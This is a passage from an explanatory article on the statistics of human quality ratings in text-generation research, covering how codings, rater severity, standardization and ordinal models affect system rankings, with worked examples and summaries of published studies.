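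Both papers used examples their authors had chosen, so neither could show how common the problem is. *How Much Does the Cardinal Treatment of Ordinal Variables Matter?* (2021) proposes a method for testing a result against a range of plausible recodings. Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some coding, but the share fell to about 25% for codings with an index of up to 0.20. Plausible codings reversed almost none of the main results that were significant at the 5% level.

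The relative size of two effects was much less stable. Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the effect of unemployment with that of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income. Across plausible codings, the average ratio ranged from about 2 to 5. Similarly, a claim that one change to a text generator improved quality twice as much as another may depend on the coding, even when both changes remain improvements under every coding.

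### Reversals in the sample and significant reversals

The break-even point for A and B describes only the ratings the researcher collected. At that point the averages are equal, and just beyond it A leads slightly. Whether that lead could be due to chance depends on the number of ratings.

With 100 independent ratings of each system and codes from 1 to 5, B leads by 0.1, which is only 0.7 standard errors. Recoding "very poor" as −1 reverses the order of the averages and gives A a lead of 0.1, which is 0.5 standard errors. Neither lead is evidence that one system is better.

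Suppose g₂, g₃ and g₄ stay at 1. A takes the lead when g₁ passes 2, but its lead becomes significant at the 5% level only when g₁ reaches about 8.7. In a small study, a plausible coding may therefore change the order without supporting the conclusion that the new leader is better. With 10,000 ratings of each system, A's lead becomes significant when g₁ reaches about 2.3, so in a large study the two thresholds almost coincide.

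A recoding can also make a difference significant without changing the ranking. With 100 ratings each, B's lead becomes significant when the top gap is about 2.6 and the other gaps are 1. A researcher who tries several codings and reports the one with the lowest p-value is running several tests, so the false-positive rate is no longer limited to the usual 5%.

Kaiser and Lepinteur found that changing the coding could remove significance mainly when the original p-value was near the threshold. About 85% of the main results with original p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance under a plausible coding, while 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stayed significant at the 5% level under every coding. A text-generation study with a few hundred ratings is more likely to produce p-values in the higher range.

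Dominance in a sample is uncertain too. E dominates A because of a difference of five percentage points at a single boundary. With 100 ratings of each system, the standard error of that difference is about seven percentage points. A new set of ratings could therefore reverse the order of the averages, even though no coding can reverse it in these data.

### A check from published category counts

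Anyone who has the number of ratings in each category can check how far a ranking depends on the codes. Two distributions from de Winter and Dodou's simulation make a good example because their averages are far apart. The first has 45%, 5%, 0%, 5% and 45% of its ratings in categories 1 to 5, for an average of 3.00. The second has 5%, 10%, 20%, 45% and 20%, for an average of 3.65.

1. **Calculate the share of ratings above each boundary.** For the polarized distribution, the shares are 55%, 50%, 50% and 45%. For the other, they are 95%, 85%, 65% and 20%.
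2. **Subtract one set from the other.** The differences are +0.40, +0.35, +0.15 and −0.25 in favour of the second distribution. If none were negative, no coding could reverse the ranking and the check could stop here. The negative difference at the top means that some coding can.
3. **Find the coding closest to equal spacing that produces a tie.** The mean of the differences is 0.1625 and their standard deviation is 0.256, so the smallest index is 0.37. Each gap is 1 − m(D − m)/s², where D is the difference at that boundary. This gives gaps of about 0.41, 0.53, 1.03 and 2.02.
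4. **Compare these gaps with what is known about the labels.** A narrow bottom gap and a wide top one match the direction of many measured labels, but the top gap here is almost five times the bottom one. With the gaps from van Praag's number experiment, the second distribution still leads by about 0.62.
5. **Test the differences as well as calculating them.** If several raters judged the same texts, the researcher can repeatedly draw new samples of texts and raters from the data, and see how often the signs of the differences change.

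The formulas in step 3 work only if all the gaps are positive. Kaiser and Lepinteur provide a more general method, with software, for cases where one isn't. They recommend reporting whether a recoding can reverse a result's sign or change its significance, and how uneven the codes must be in each case. With more than two systems, the check applies to each pair whose order matters.

The first two steps take a few minutes with a spreadsheet, but they require the category counts or a chart that shows them. The averages alone aren't enough, because 3.7 and 3.6 could come from A and B, whose order depends on the codes, or from two systems whose order is the same under every coding.

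## What the choice has done to results in text-generation studies

Category counts can show that a different coding would reverse a ranking. To learn whether the choice has changed real conclusions, researchers have to analyse the same ratings in two ways or compare them with another kind of judgement. A few have done this with ratings of text. They found the most serious problems in a simulation and in an experiment that changed several things at once. Reanalyses of real ratings have changed little.

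### Detecting a true difference

Howcroft and Rieser studied how much a researcher loses by treating ratings as interval data. They fitted ordered-probit models to existing ratings of summaries, chat replies, restaurant descriptions and other generated texts. These models gave them realistic values for the thresholds and for the variation between raters and between items, which they used to generate artificial ratings of two systems.

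Howcroft and Rieser simulated experiments with 50, 100 or 500 items per system and 3 or 10 raters per text. The true difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the distance between neighbouring thresholds to the whole distance. They ran 100 experiments for each combination of settings and analysed the data with both an ordinal and a linear mixed-effects model. Both models allow raters to differ in how generous they are and in which system they prefer. They measured statistical power, the share of experiments in which a model found a significant difference.

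The ordinal model had more power than the linear model in every combination, and with 50 items it did about as well as the linear model with 100. Its advantage was largest when the difference between systems was small and the ratings varied a lot, which is common in practice. In the real datasets, nine of the 12 estimated differences between systems were smaller than three quarters of the distance between thresholds. With 100 items and three ratings per text, a researcher would need the ordinal model to detect a difference of that size 80% of the time, unless the ratings varied little.

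Differences in generosity between raters probably explain part of this advantage. Suppose one system's latent quality is 0.5 higher than another's, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. If a rater's impressions of the two systems centre on 3.0 and 3.5, the average ratings are 0.48 apart. If a more generous rater's impressions of the same texts are all 2 points higher, the averages are only 0.20 apart, because so many texts reach the top category. The two raters agree about the systems, but in a linear model the gap between 0.48 and 0.20 counts as disagreement and makes the estimate of the overall difference less certain. An ordinal model can account for the gap by the ceiling. In the paper's appendix, the ordinal model's advantage nearly disappears when variation is extremely low, which fits this explanation.

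The simulation favours the ordinal model because an ordered-probit model generated the data. The results show how much power a linear model loses if raters behave as the ordered-probit model assumes, but they aren't evidence that raters behave this way.

Howcroft and Rieser also never simulated two equally good systems, so they have no false-positive rates. This matters because a test that gives too many false positives also appears more powerful. Their p-values for the linear model allow for a small number of raters, but those from the ordinal software rely on a normal approximation that does not. Their smallest experiments had only 12 raters, and with so few, a nominal 5% test based on this approximation could give false positives 7% or 8% of the time. That could explain some of the ordinal model's advantage, but not all of it.

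The result also applies less directly to five-point ratings because the main simulations used values from six-point scales. The only five-point dataset had unusually extreme variation, so Howcroft and Rieser used it only in the appendix. They counted significant differences, so their finding is about missed differences and does not show how often the averages put the wrong system first.

### Ratings as utilities

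In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky use economic theory to work out when averaging ratings captures people's preferences. Economists call the benefit a person gets from something its utility. Ordinal utility only ranks options, while cardinal utility also measures how far apart they are, which makes it an interval scale in Stevens's sense.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat a text generator as a lottery that produces one of many possible texts. The average of a rater's scores then estimates the lottery's expected utility. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justifies ranking lotteries by expected utility if a person's preferences meet four conditions, including transitivity (someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z). No similar theorem justifies averaging ordinal utilities.

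Another condition, independence, may fail for generated text. It requires that anyone who prefers system X to system Y still prefer X after the same share of a third system's output is mixed into both. Suppose a company cannot use any system that writes offensive text, and the third system sometimes does. After mixing, the company can use neither system, so it no longer prefers X, even though X still has the higher average rating.

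Averaging ratings from several people requires more than averaging one person's. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a proof by Craig Boutilier that relies on everyone agreeing on the best and worst possible outcomes and giving them the same values. They think translation studies might achieve this by showing raters a correct and an incorrect translation. This wouldn't work for stories, because they can be good in too many different ways.

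#### How rounding can reverse a preference

Even a rater who sees all the categories as equally wide loses information by choosing one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a rater who perceives quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up, so anything above 2 and up to 3 gets a 3. The average rating is then the average quality plus the average amount added by rounding. If rounding adds more to the worse system's average than to the better system's, and the difference is larger than the gap in quality, the worse system gets the higher average.

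Two more invented systems, F and G, show how this can happen with two texts each.

| | F | G |
|---|---:|---:|
| First text, quality and rating | 2.9 → 3 | 2.1 → 3 |
| Second text, quality and rating | 3.9 → 4 | 4.1 → 5 |
| Average quality | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| **Average rating** | **3.5** | **4.0** |

F's texts are better than G's by 0.3 on average. Rounding adds 0.1 to the score of each of F's texts and 0.9 to each of G's, so G leads by 0.5. Rounding always adds less than 1 to a text's score, so it can't reverse a difference in average quality of 1 or more. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that differences between a new system and its best competitor are often much smaller than 1.

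The example works because all of F's texts lie just below a boundary and all of G's lie just above one. A real system's texts are likely to be more spread out. If quality follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of half a category, away from the ends of the scale, rounding adds almost exactly 0.5 to any system's average, so it can change the difference between two systems by less than 0.005. With a standard deviation of a quarter of a category, the change could be nearly 0.2. Variation between raters also reduces the effect, because people who perceive the same text slightly differently will not all round it the same way. Rounding is therefore a much less likely cause of reversed rankings than a ceiling combined with unequal spreads, unless each system's ratings are nearly all alike.

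### Two ways of judging the same storytellers

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also ran an experiment with stories by human writers and by four sizes of the language model GPT-3 (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest). Ninety crowdworkers each read five stories from every source, without knowing which were written by humans.

The workers first answered questions such as "what is the % chance that writer A is better than writer E?", a method Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call system-level probabilistic assessment. The workers then rated one story by each writer on a scale from 1 to 5.

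The researchers expected readers to prefer each model to the next smaller one, to prefer the human writer to ada, and to have no preference between the human writer and davinci. Brackets in the table show the strictest significance level (1%, 5% or 10%) that a result met after correction for multiple tests.

| Writers compared | Expected result | Average stated chance that the first is better | First writer's average rating minus the second's |
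|---|---|---:|---:|
| Babbage and ada | Babbage better | 68.8% (1%) | +0.644 (1%) |
| Curie and babbage | Curie better | 63.0% (1%) | +0.322 (not significant) |
| Davinci and curie | Davinci better | 57.5% (1%) | +0.244 (not significant) |
| Ada and human | Human better | 42.0% (10%) | −0.822 (1%) |
| Human and davinci | No difference | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.389 (10%) |

At the 10% significance level, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky used, the stated probabilities recovered all five expected results and the averaged ratings recovered only two. At the more usual 5% level, the probabilities would recover four, missing the preference for the human writer over ada. The ratings would recover three, because they would no longer show a significant difference between the human writer and davinci, where none was expected.

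The averages did not reverse any of the expected preferences between models. They put the four sizes of GPT-3 in the expected order, but two of the leads were too uncertain to be significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rejected a shortage of data as the explanation because they calculated that all their tests had power close to 1 at the 0.1% level if the observed differences were the true ones. That calculation can't be right for the two differences that were not significant even at the 10% level. If either were the true difference, a repeat of the experiment would reach the 0.1% level less than 15% of the time.

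The remaining failure is davinci's lead over the human writer. A tie was expected because, in an earlier study by Clark and colleagues, people could not tell davinci's text from human text. But readers who can't tell which story a person wrote may still like one better, so davinci's higher average may reflect what they preferred. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had also shortened any human story that was longer than the longest machine-written one for the same prompt, which may have left some without an ending.

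The two methods also differ in ways that have nothing to do with averaging:

- A stated probability drew on five stories by each writer, whereas a rating covered only one. If most of the noise in the ratings came from differences between stories, rating all five could have made the averages about twice as precise.
- The probability question asked workers to compare two writers directly. The rating question asked about one story at a time.
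- Workers gave the probabilities first, which may have influenced their ratings.

The researchers also averaged the stated probabilities and analysed them with a t-test, which assumes that people who answer "70%" mean much the same thing by it. So the experiment compares two kinds of average, and gives a reason to ask readers about whole systems after they have seen several texts. To isolate the effect of treating the ratings as numbers, someone would have to fit an ordinal model to the same 90 sets of ratings.

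### Ratings and rankings of summaries

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, compared rating with ranking, which has no categories. For each of 100 news articles, they took summaries from four systems and the reference summary supplied with the article. In one study, people rated each summary on a seven-point scale. In another, they ranked the five summaries of each article from best to worst. The researchers ran both studies once for coherence and once for repetition, with 60 annotators and 1,500 judgements in each study.

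| Source of the summaries | Coherence: average rating | Coherence: average rank | Repetition: average rating | Repetition: average rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BART | 5.25 | 1.73 | 5.85 | 2.88 |
| Pointer generator | 4.81 | 2.68 | 5.63 | 2.92 |
| Reference summaries | 4.33 | 3.31 | 6.14 | 2.41 |
| Abstractive sentence rewriter | 4.17 | 3.17 | 4.88 | 3.51 |
| Seneca | 3.52 | 4.11 | 5.16 | 3.27 |

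Higher ratings and lower ranks are better. The five sources form ten pairs, so the two tasks give 20 comparisons, and rating and ranking give different orders in only one. The reference summaries were rated slightly better than the sentence rewriter for coherence but ranked slightly worse, and the difference was not significant with either method. Both methods give the same order for repetition, even though most ratings were in the top category.

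Steen and Markert found that systems' average ratings were stable, although annotators often disagreed about individual summaries. They repeatedly split the judgements into two halves that shared no annotators or articles, and correlated the system averages from each half. The average correlation was 0.96 for coherence and 0.95 for repetition.

This is good evidence that uneven categories did not distort the order, because people who rank texts don't use the categories. But an average rank also treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from fourth to fifth, so this doesn't test averaging itself. There were also few opportunities for a reversal, because the study had only five sources and some were far apart.

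Steen and Markert found a much larger problem in how researchers test differences between averages. The usual t-test assumes that every judgement is independent, but one annotator normally judges many summaries. They simulated ratings of equally good systems, with 100 articles and three judgements per summary. When the same three annotators judged every summary, tests at the 5% level found a significant difference about 40% of the time. A randomization test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, had the same problem. With 60 annotators, the false-positive rate was still about 3 percentage points too high.

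Ignoring who gave the ratings can produce false findings because annotators differ in which systems they like. Three people may happen to share a slight preference, and having them judge 100 articles measures that preference precisely but doesn't show whether other people share it. Researchers can avoid this error by using a mixed-effects model, or by first averaging the judgements within groups that share no annotators or articles. Of the 95 evaluation studies in Steen and Markert's survey of summarization papers, only 26 fully described how they assigned annotators, and in almost all of those a few people judged everything. In studies like these, ignoring who gave the ratings is probably a bigger source of false findings than treating the five categories as the numbers 1 to 5.

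### Linear results rerun with ordinal models

*Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, because it analyses the same ratings in both ways. In the study, 216 people, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, watched clips from live television and rated the quality of the captions from 1 to 7. The captions came either from the original broadcast or from speech-recognition software, and appeared either in time with the sound or after a delay. The study collected 4,832 ratings of caption quality and the same number of ratings of how well people understood the clips.

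Thompson and colleagues used linear mixed models for their main analysis, then refitted three of them as ordinal models. Of the 13 main effects and interactions in these three models, 12 led to the same conclusion at the 5% level. The exception was the three-way interaction between hearing status, delay and caption type, whose p-value fell from 0.056 in the linear model to 0.018 in the ordinal one. Liddell and Kruschke had warned that models that treat ordered categories as numbers can mislead about interactions.

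The other 12 test statistics were all somewhat lower in the ordinal models. Statistics from two kinds of model aren't strictly comparable, but these results give little sign of the large gain in power that Howcroft and Rieser found in their simulations.

Thompson and colleagues attribute the agreement to how their ratings were distributed. Under every condition, the lowest and highest categories each contained fewer than 21% of the quality ratings. The conclusions also held for the understanding ratings, up to 37% of which were in the highest category. However, many of the effects were too large for any reasonable analysis to miss. Delay, for example, lowered the average quality rating of broadcast captions from 5.09 to 3.66.

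In the closest comparison, between the two kinds of captions without delay, speech-recognition captions averaged 5.20 and broadcast captions 5.09 (p = 0.057 in the linear model). A close result like this is more likely to depend on the choice of analysis, but Thompson and colleagues' side-by-side tables give only the main effects and interactions.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) describes a similar check on ratings of written comments' logical accuracy. Some comments contained fallacies, and the researchers varied whether the comments were labeled as written by a person, an AI system or both. Refitting the analysis with ordinal models did not change the substantive conclusions, so the researchers did not report those models in detail.

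Two such checks can't show how often the choice matters. Researchers who find that an ordinal model changes their main result may report only that model, and readers would never learn that the two analyses disagreed. So checks that confirm the original analysis are probably easier to find in print than those that contradict it.

### Averages for individual texts

Averaging does more obvious damage when only a few people rate each text and a researcher wants to rank the texts themselves. *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examines SummEval, a widely used collection of summaries that three annotators rated from 1 to 5. The average of three such ratings can take 13 values, including fractions such as 4/3.

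To test whether these extra levels mean anything, Hu and colleagues had people compare pairs of summaries directly. The new judgements agreed with the averages for 88% of pairs whose averages were neighbouring whole numbers, such as 1 and 2, but for only 42% of pairs with a whole number and a neighbouring fraction, such as 1 and 4/3.

A difference of 1/3 between average ratings would be harder to see than a difference of 1 even if the categories were evenly spaced. A text with an average of 4/3 has two ratings of 1 and one of 2, so it differs from a text with an average of 1 by a single annotator's choice. Hu and colleagues conclude that the fractional values are not real levels of quality, but their result is better evidence that three ratings are too few to separate similar texts than that the categories are uneven. Errors in individual ratings tend to cancel out when a system's average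 covers hundreds of texts.

*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), the source of some of the ratings that Howcroft and Rieser reused, avoids the problem by comparing texts' median ratings. The median of 1, 1 and 2 is 1, so a text with those ratings ties with one that got three 1s.

### How often rankings have changed

No published study appears to have refitted the ratings from a collection of text-generation papers with an ordinal model and counted how many rankings changed. One reason is that ordinal models are rare. Even in human-computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso found only ten uses of cumulative link models, the family that includes the ordered-probit model, in the 94 papers they examined. Howcroft and Rieser fitted ordinal models to real ratings of several systems, but they did not report whether averaging would have ranked any of those systems differently.

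The closest large study uses scores from automatic metrics instead of human ratings. In *Better than Average*, Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021) reanalysed 296 evaluations of systems for summarization, translation, dialogue and image captioning. They compared the mean with the median and with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each input as a contest in which the higher-scoring system wins. This model uses only the order of the scores on each input, so recoding the scores without changing their order can't affect its results.

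| Methods compared | Pairs of systems in a different order | Evaluations with a different top system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean and median | 4% | 18% |
| Mean and Bradley-Terry | 9% | 40% |

Reordering a small share of pairs can often change the winner because these evaluations were large, averaging about 250 pairs of systems each. Many of the systems near the top were probably almost tied.

These percentages can't be applied directly to human ratings. Peyrard and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the mean and the median to outliers, which have less room to occur on a five-point scale. They attribute much of the disagreement with the Bradley-Terry model to the way it compares systems on the same inputs, while the mean and median ignore which scores share an input. That difference would matter for ratings too, but it is unrelated to the distances between categories.

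How often a ranking could change under plausible codings is known only for research on wellbeing, where Kaiser and Lepinteur put it at about a quarter of estimates. The share may well be higher in text-generation studies, which often compare similar systems using few ratings. Many of the rankings that could change would probably rest on leads too small to distinguish from chance.

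## What a single average leaves out

If the five categories are equally spaced, the codes 1 to 5 measure quality correctly, and B's average of 3.7 means higher average quality than A's 3.6. The averages still omit most of what someone choosing between the two systems would want to know.

### Spread and rare failures

| | A | B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Standard deviation | 0.80 | 1.23 |
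| "Very poor" | 0% | 10% |
| "Poor" or worse | 10% | 15% |
| "Good" or better | 60% | 65% |
| "Very good" | 10% | 30% |

The average only loosely limits the other figures. A system that averages 3.7 can have a standard deviation as low as 0.46, if every rating is "fair" or "good", or as high as 1.87, if every rating is "very poor" or "very good". In the second case, almost a third of its ratings would be "very poor".

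The evidence that B fails more often is also much stronger than the evidence that it is better on average. If all 100 ratings of each system are independent, B's lead of 0.1 is less than one standard error. But if both systems were equally likely to be called "very poor", a split as lopsided as ten to none would occur in fewer than two studies out of 1,000.

System A may still fail sometimes, even though it received no "very poor" ratings. A system that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of receiving no "very poor" ratings in 100. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a researcher would need 299 ratings with no failures.

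Whether B's failures should outweigh its lead depends on what happens to a text after the system writes it. If nobody checks B's texts, someone who reads ten of them has a 65% chance of getting at least one that is very poor. A small lead in the average doesn't make up for a text that gives a patient the wrong dose. An organization that uses unchecked texts may do better to set a limit, such as no more than 1% "very poor", and compare averages only among the systems that meet it. A system that exceeds the limit can't make up for it with many excellent texts, as it could if the bottom category were only given a low code.

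If an editor reads three drafts and keeps the best, B's wide spread becomes an advantage. At least one of the three is "very good" 66% of the time with B and 27% with A. The only downside of the bad drafts is the time the editor spends rejecting them.

Researchers who study the quality of phone, video and internet services have long averaged ratings in the same way. Tobias Hoßfeld and colleagues argued in *QoE Beyond the MOS* (2016) that providers need to know how the scores are distributed, because they want to ensure that a certain share of users gets satisfactory quality.

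### Where the spread comes from

These calculations assume that a "very poor" rating means a very poor text. It might instead come from a rater with unusual tastes, or from one who rates everything low. Suppose 20 people each rate the same 20 texts by B, and the 400 ratings fall into the five categories in the usual proportions. At least three patterns would produce exactly those proportions:

- **Texts of uneven quality.** Everyone agrees that two of the texts are very poor, one is poor, four are fair, seven are good and six are very good.
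- **Disagreement about particular texts.** Every text gets two ratings of "very poor", one of "poor" and so on, but from different people each time. No text is better than the others overall, and no rater is harsher.
- **Different use of the scale.** Two people call every text "very poor", one calls every text "poor", and so on.

The average is 3.7 and the standard deviation is 1.23 in all three cases. A reader can distinguish them only by looking at the individual ratings, grouped by text and by rater.

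| Pattern | Standard deviation of the texts' averages | Standard deviation of the raters' averages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Texts of uneven quality | 1.23 | 0 |
| Disagreement about particular texts | 0 | 0 |
| Different use of the scale | 0 | 1.23 |

Real ratings mix all three, and each needs a different response. If the texts are uneven, a developer can study the two bad ones and try to fix the cause. If people disagree about particular texts, there may be no single fix, because a change that pleases some readers may annoy others. If two people call everything by B "very poor", the researcher should look at how they rated A. If they rated A just as low, they are probably harsh raters, but if they rated A normally, they dislike B.

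The pattern also determines how precise the average is. Treating the 400 ratings as independent gives a standard error of 0.06. If the spread comes entirely from the texts, there are effectively only 20 observations, the standard error is about 0.3, and only adding texts would reduce it. If the spread comes entirely from the raters, only adding raters would reduce the error.

### Disagreement about the same text

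*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how averaging can hide disagreement. Two judges respond to a statement about a text on a four-point scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"). One answers "disagree" (2) and the other "strongly agree" (4). Their average is 3, or "agree", which neither judge chose.

Averages can also make a disputed text look the same as an undisputed one. Hu and colleagues point out that ratings of 2, 3 and 4 have the same average as three ratings of 3. They worry that the steps between categories may be unequal, but even with equal steps, the average hides the disagreement among the first text's readers.

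The standard deviation of a text's ratings separates these two texts, but it doesn't show whether people took opposite sides. Ratings of 1, 1, 3 and 3 have the same standard deviation as 2, 2, 4 and 4. Only in the second set do some people call the text bad while others call it good. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an "opposition index" for this purpose:

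index = 2 × (the smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − the middle share)

On a five-point scale, the low share covers the bottom two categories and the high share the top two. The index is 0 for the ratings 1, 1, 3 and 3, and 1 for the ratings 2, 2, 4 and 4. It is also 1 for 1, 1, 5 and 5. The index doesn't measure how far ratings are from the middle, so it doesn't depend on the spacing between categories, but it also treats mild and extreme opposition alike.

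In a set of offensive-language ratings, one comment criticized men who call their girlfriends insulting names, and quoted the names. Three people rated it not offensive (0) and two rated it offensive (2). The average, 0.8, is close to the middle category, "maybe" (1), which nobody chose. One group was probably judging the comment's purpose and the other its words. A researcher who saw only the average would think the comment was a borderline case.

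Disagreement can also mislead researchers who use agreement statistics to check a set of ratings. In *Beyond correlation*, Aparna Elangovan and colleagues reanalysed the coherence ratings that three experts had given the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, the collection Hu and colleagues also used. Elangovan's team compared the experts' ratings with those of a language model, Mistral Large, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

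| Summaries | Agreement among the experts | Agreement between the experts' median and the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| All three experts chose the same category (12%) | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| All three chose different categories (21%) | 0.19 | 0.55 |

Across all the summaries, the model seems to agree with the experts almost as well as they agree with one another. Much of this apparent agreement comes from summaries on which the experts disagreed, where almost any rating would compare well. If two people choose different categories, even a random third rating either matches one of them or matches neither, which is no worse than they did with each other.

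The 1.00 exaggerates the model's shortfall because it results from how Elangovan and colleagues selected those summaries. A fourth expert would not have matched the other three every time either. The model also put these summaries in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.62, slightly above the 0.56 for the whole set. Part of the problem was that it never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

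The experts agreed most about summaries at either end of the scale. For summaries with a median of 2, 3 or 4, only about 60% of individual ratings matched the median. A text's average near the middle of the scale is therefore a reason to look at its individual ratings.

### Severe and lenient raters

Rater severity is a rater's tendency to give lower or higher categories than other raters give the same text. Training reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations as minor or major, and converted the marks to scores. Translators who judged the same texts still produced quite different distributions of scores. Riley and colleagues suspect that the translators disagreed about which errors were major.

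Differences between groups of raters can be as large as differences between systems. In *MOS-Bias* (2026), a study of speech-quality ratings, men's average ratings were 0.11 higher than women's, both for recordings of male speakers (2.93 and 2.82) and for recordings of female speakers (3.07 and 2.96). If men had rated B and women had rated A, a gap of this size could account for B's whole lead.

A rater's severity affects the difference between two systems' averages when that rater judges one system more often than the other. If the same people rate both systems equally often, severity cancels out, apart from effects at the ends of the scale. For example, if one rater places every text a category lower than everyone else does, and judges 30% of system A's texts but only 10% of system B's, A's average falls by 0.3 and B's by 0.1. If the systems are equally good, B then leads by 0.2.

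The simplest remedy is to have the same person judge every system's output for a given input. Riley and colleagues tested this by drawing simulated studies from their data and checking how often all the significant differences kept the same direction when a study was repeated. For English-to-German translations, having one person judge all the outputs for each input made this roughly twice as frequent as assigning texts without restriction.

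A correlation doesn't measure a rater's severity, because it stays the same if the rater adds a fixed amount to every score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined language models that grade essays from 0 to 1,000. The models differed in severity by as much as 219 points, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

### What standardizing removes

Researchers can also correct for severity after collecting the ratings. The usual method is to standardize each rater's scores:

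standardized score = (rating − the rater's average) / the rater's standard deviation

*ELQA* (2022), which presents a collection of questions and answers about English, did this with 1-to-5 ratings of generated answers. The paper's reason was that some raters could be more generous than others and still agree about which systems were better.

Three invented raters, who judge the same three texts, show what the method achieves.

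| Rater | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation | Standardized scores |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Severe | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.82 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Lenient | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.82 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Uses the whole scale | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 1.63 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

Subtracting each rater's average from their ratings removes the difference in level between the severe and lenient raters. Dividing the results by each rater's standard deviation then removes the difference in spread between these raters and the one who uses the whole scale.

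Standardizing each rater's scores does not correct for unequal gaps between categories. It replaces each rating *x* with *a* + *bx*, with a different *a* and *b* for each rater, so equal gaps stay equal. Suppose the severe rater sees the step from "very poor" to "poor" as half as large as the step from "poor" to "fair". The three texts' true positions are then 0, 1 and 3, which standardize to −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34, with steps of 0.80 and 1.60. Standardizing the codes 1, 2 and 3 instead gives two steps of 1.22.

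For the same reason, standardizing can't settle whether A or B is better. If one person gave all 200 ratings, B would still have the higher average with the codes 1 to 5, and A would still have the higher average if "very poor" were recoded as −1.

Standardizing can also remove real differences. Each rater's standardized scores average zero, so if each rater judges only one system, every system also averages zero, however good or bad it is. Standardizing can also inflate a rare rating from someone who seldom varies. Someone who gives nineteen texts a 4 and one text a 5 has a standard deviation of 0.22, so the 5 becomes a standardized score of 4.36, compared with 1.41 for someone who uses all five categories equally often.

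Standardizing ratings can change a ranking, as it did for the translation systems in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), but the change doesn't show which order is right. Riley and colleagues found that standardizing made rankings more stable, especially when a few raters had done most of the rating or rater assignment was unrestricted. They recommend it only weakly, because the gains were smaller in well-designed studies, and they warn that a more stable ranking could still be further from the truth. Another option is to estimate each rater's severity in a statistical model, as *Rating the Raters* (2026) does for ratings of hate speech.

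### Averages from different studies

Raters also tend to use the whole scale, whatever the quality of the texts. Psychologists call this range-equalizing bias. If all the texts are good, the weakest may get a lower rating than it would among worse texts.

In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured this bias with recordings from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesizers. Listeners had already rated these sources together, from "very bad" to "very good". Cooper and Yamagishi then ran four new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 sources, respectively.

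In the original test, no recording from the top 11 sources received the lowest rating. When new listeners heard only those 11 sources, they gave the lowest rating many times, even though five of the sources were natural human speech. The lowest-ranked source's average fell by 1.28, while the largest rise for any source in the new tests was 0.15. High ratings were still the most common, so listeners kept some sense of absolute quality.

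Part of the fall may be due to selection. Cooper and Yamagishi chose the 11 sources for their high averages, some of which were probably a little high by chance. But each average was based on 304 ratings, so chance is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the 1.28-point fall.

The narrower test was also better at separating similar systems, finding 25 significant differences among the 11 sources, compared with two in the original test. The low ratings therefore carried information about which sources were worse, but a reader who compared the two sets of averages would wrongly conclude that the recordings had deteriorated.

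Published ratings of the same system may already have fallen because the systems rated beside it improved. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the speech synthesizer Tacotron 2 averaged 4.53 in a 2018 study, 4.20 in one from 2020 and 3.01 in one from 2022. The listeners, sentences and training data also differed, so we can't attribute the whole decline to stronger competition. The size of the effect for written text is unknown, but a text generator that scored 3.7 beside the systems of 2020 would probably score lower beside those of 2026.

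Standardizing doesn't make separate studies comparable, because it sets the average of each study to zero. Cooper and colleagues advise researchers comparing their system with an older one to include the older system in their own test instead of citing its published average.

### What to report beside the average

The number of ratings in each category restores most of the information missing from an average. In *Fundamental Advantages of Considering Quality of Experience Distributions over Mean Opinion Scores*, Seufert (2019) shows that readers can calculate the average, the standard deviation, the median and the share of "poor or worse" ratings from these five counts. In one of his examples, the counts from "bad" to "excellent" are 11, 25, 18, 7 and 1 for one test condition, with an average of 2.39, and 13, 15, 16, 21 and 3 for another, with an average of 2.79. The second average is higher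 mainly because there were fewer "poor" and more "good" ratings, while the share of "bad" ratings was almost the same, at 18% and 19%.

A report should list the share of ratings in the lowest category separately, with a confidence interval. For B, the interval runs from about 5% to 17%, so 100 ratings are enough to show that B has a problem but too few to estimate precisely how common it is.

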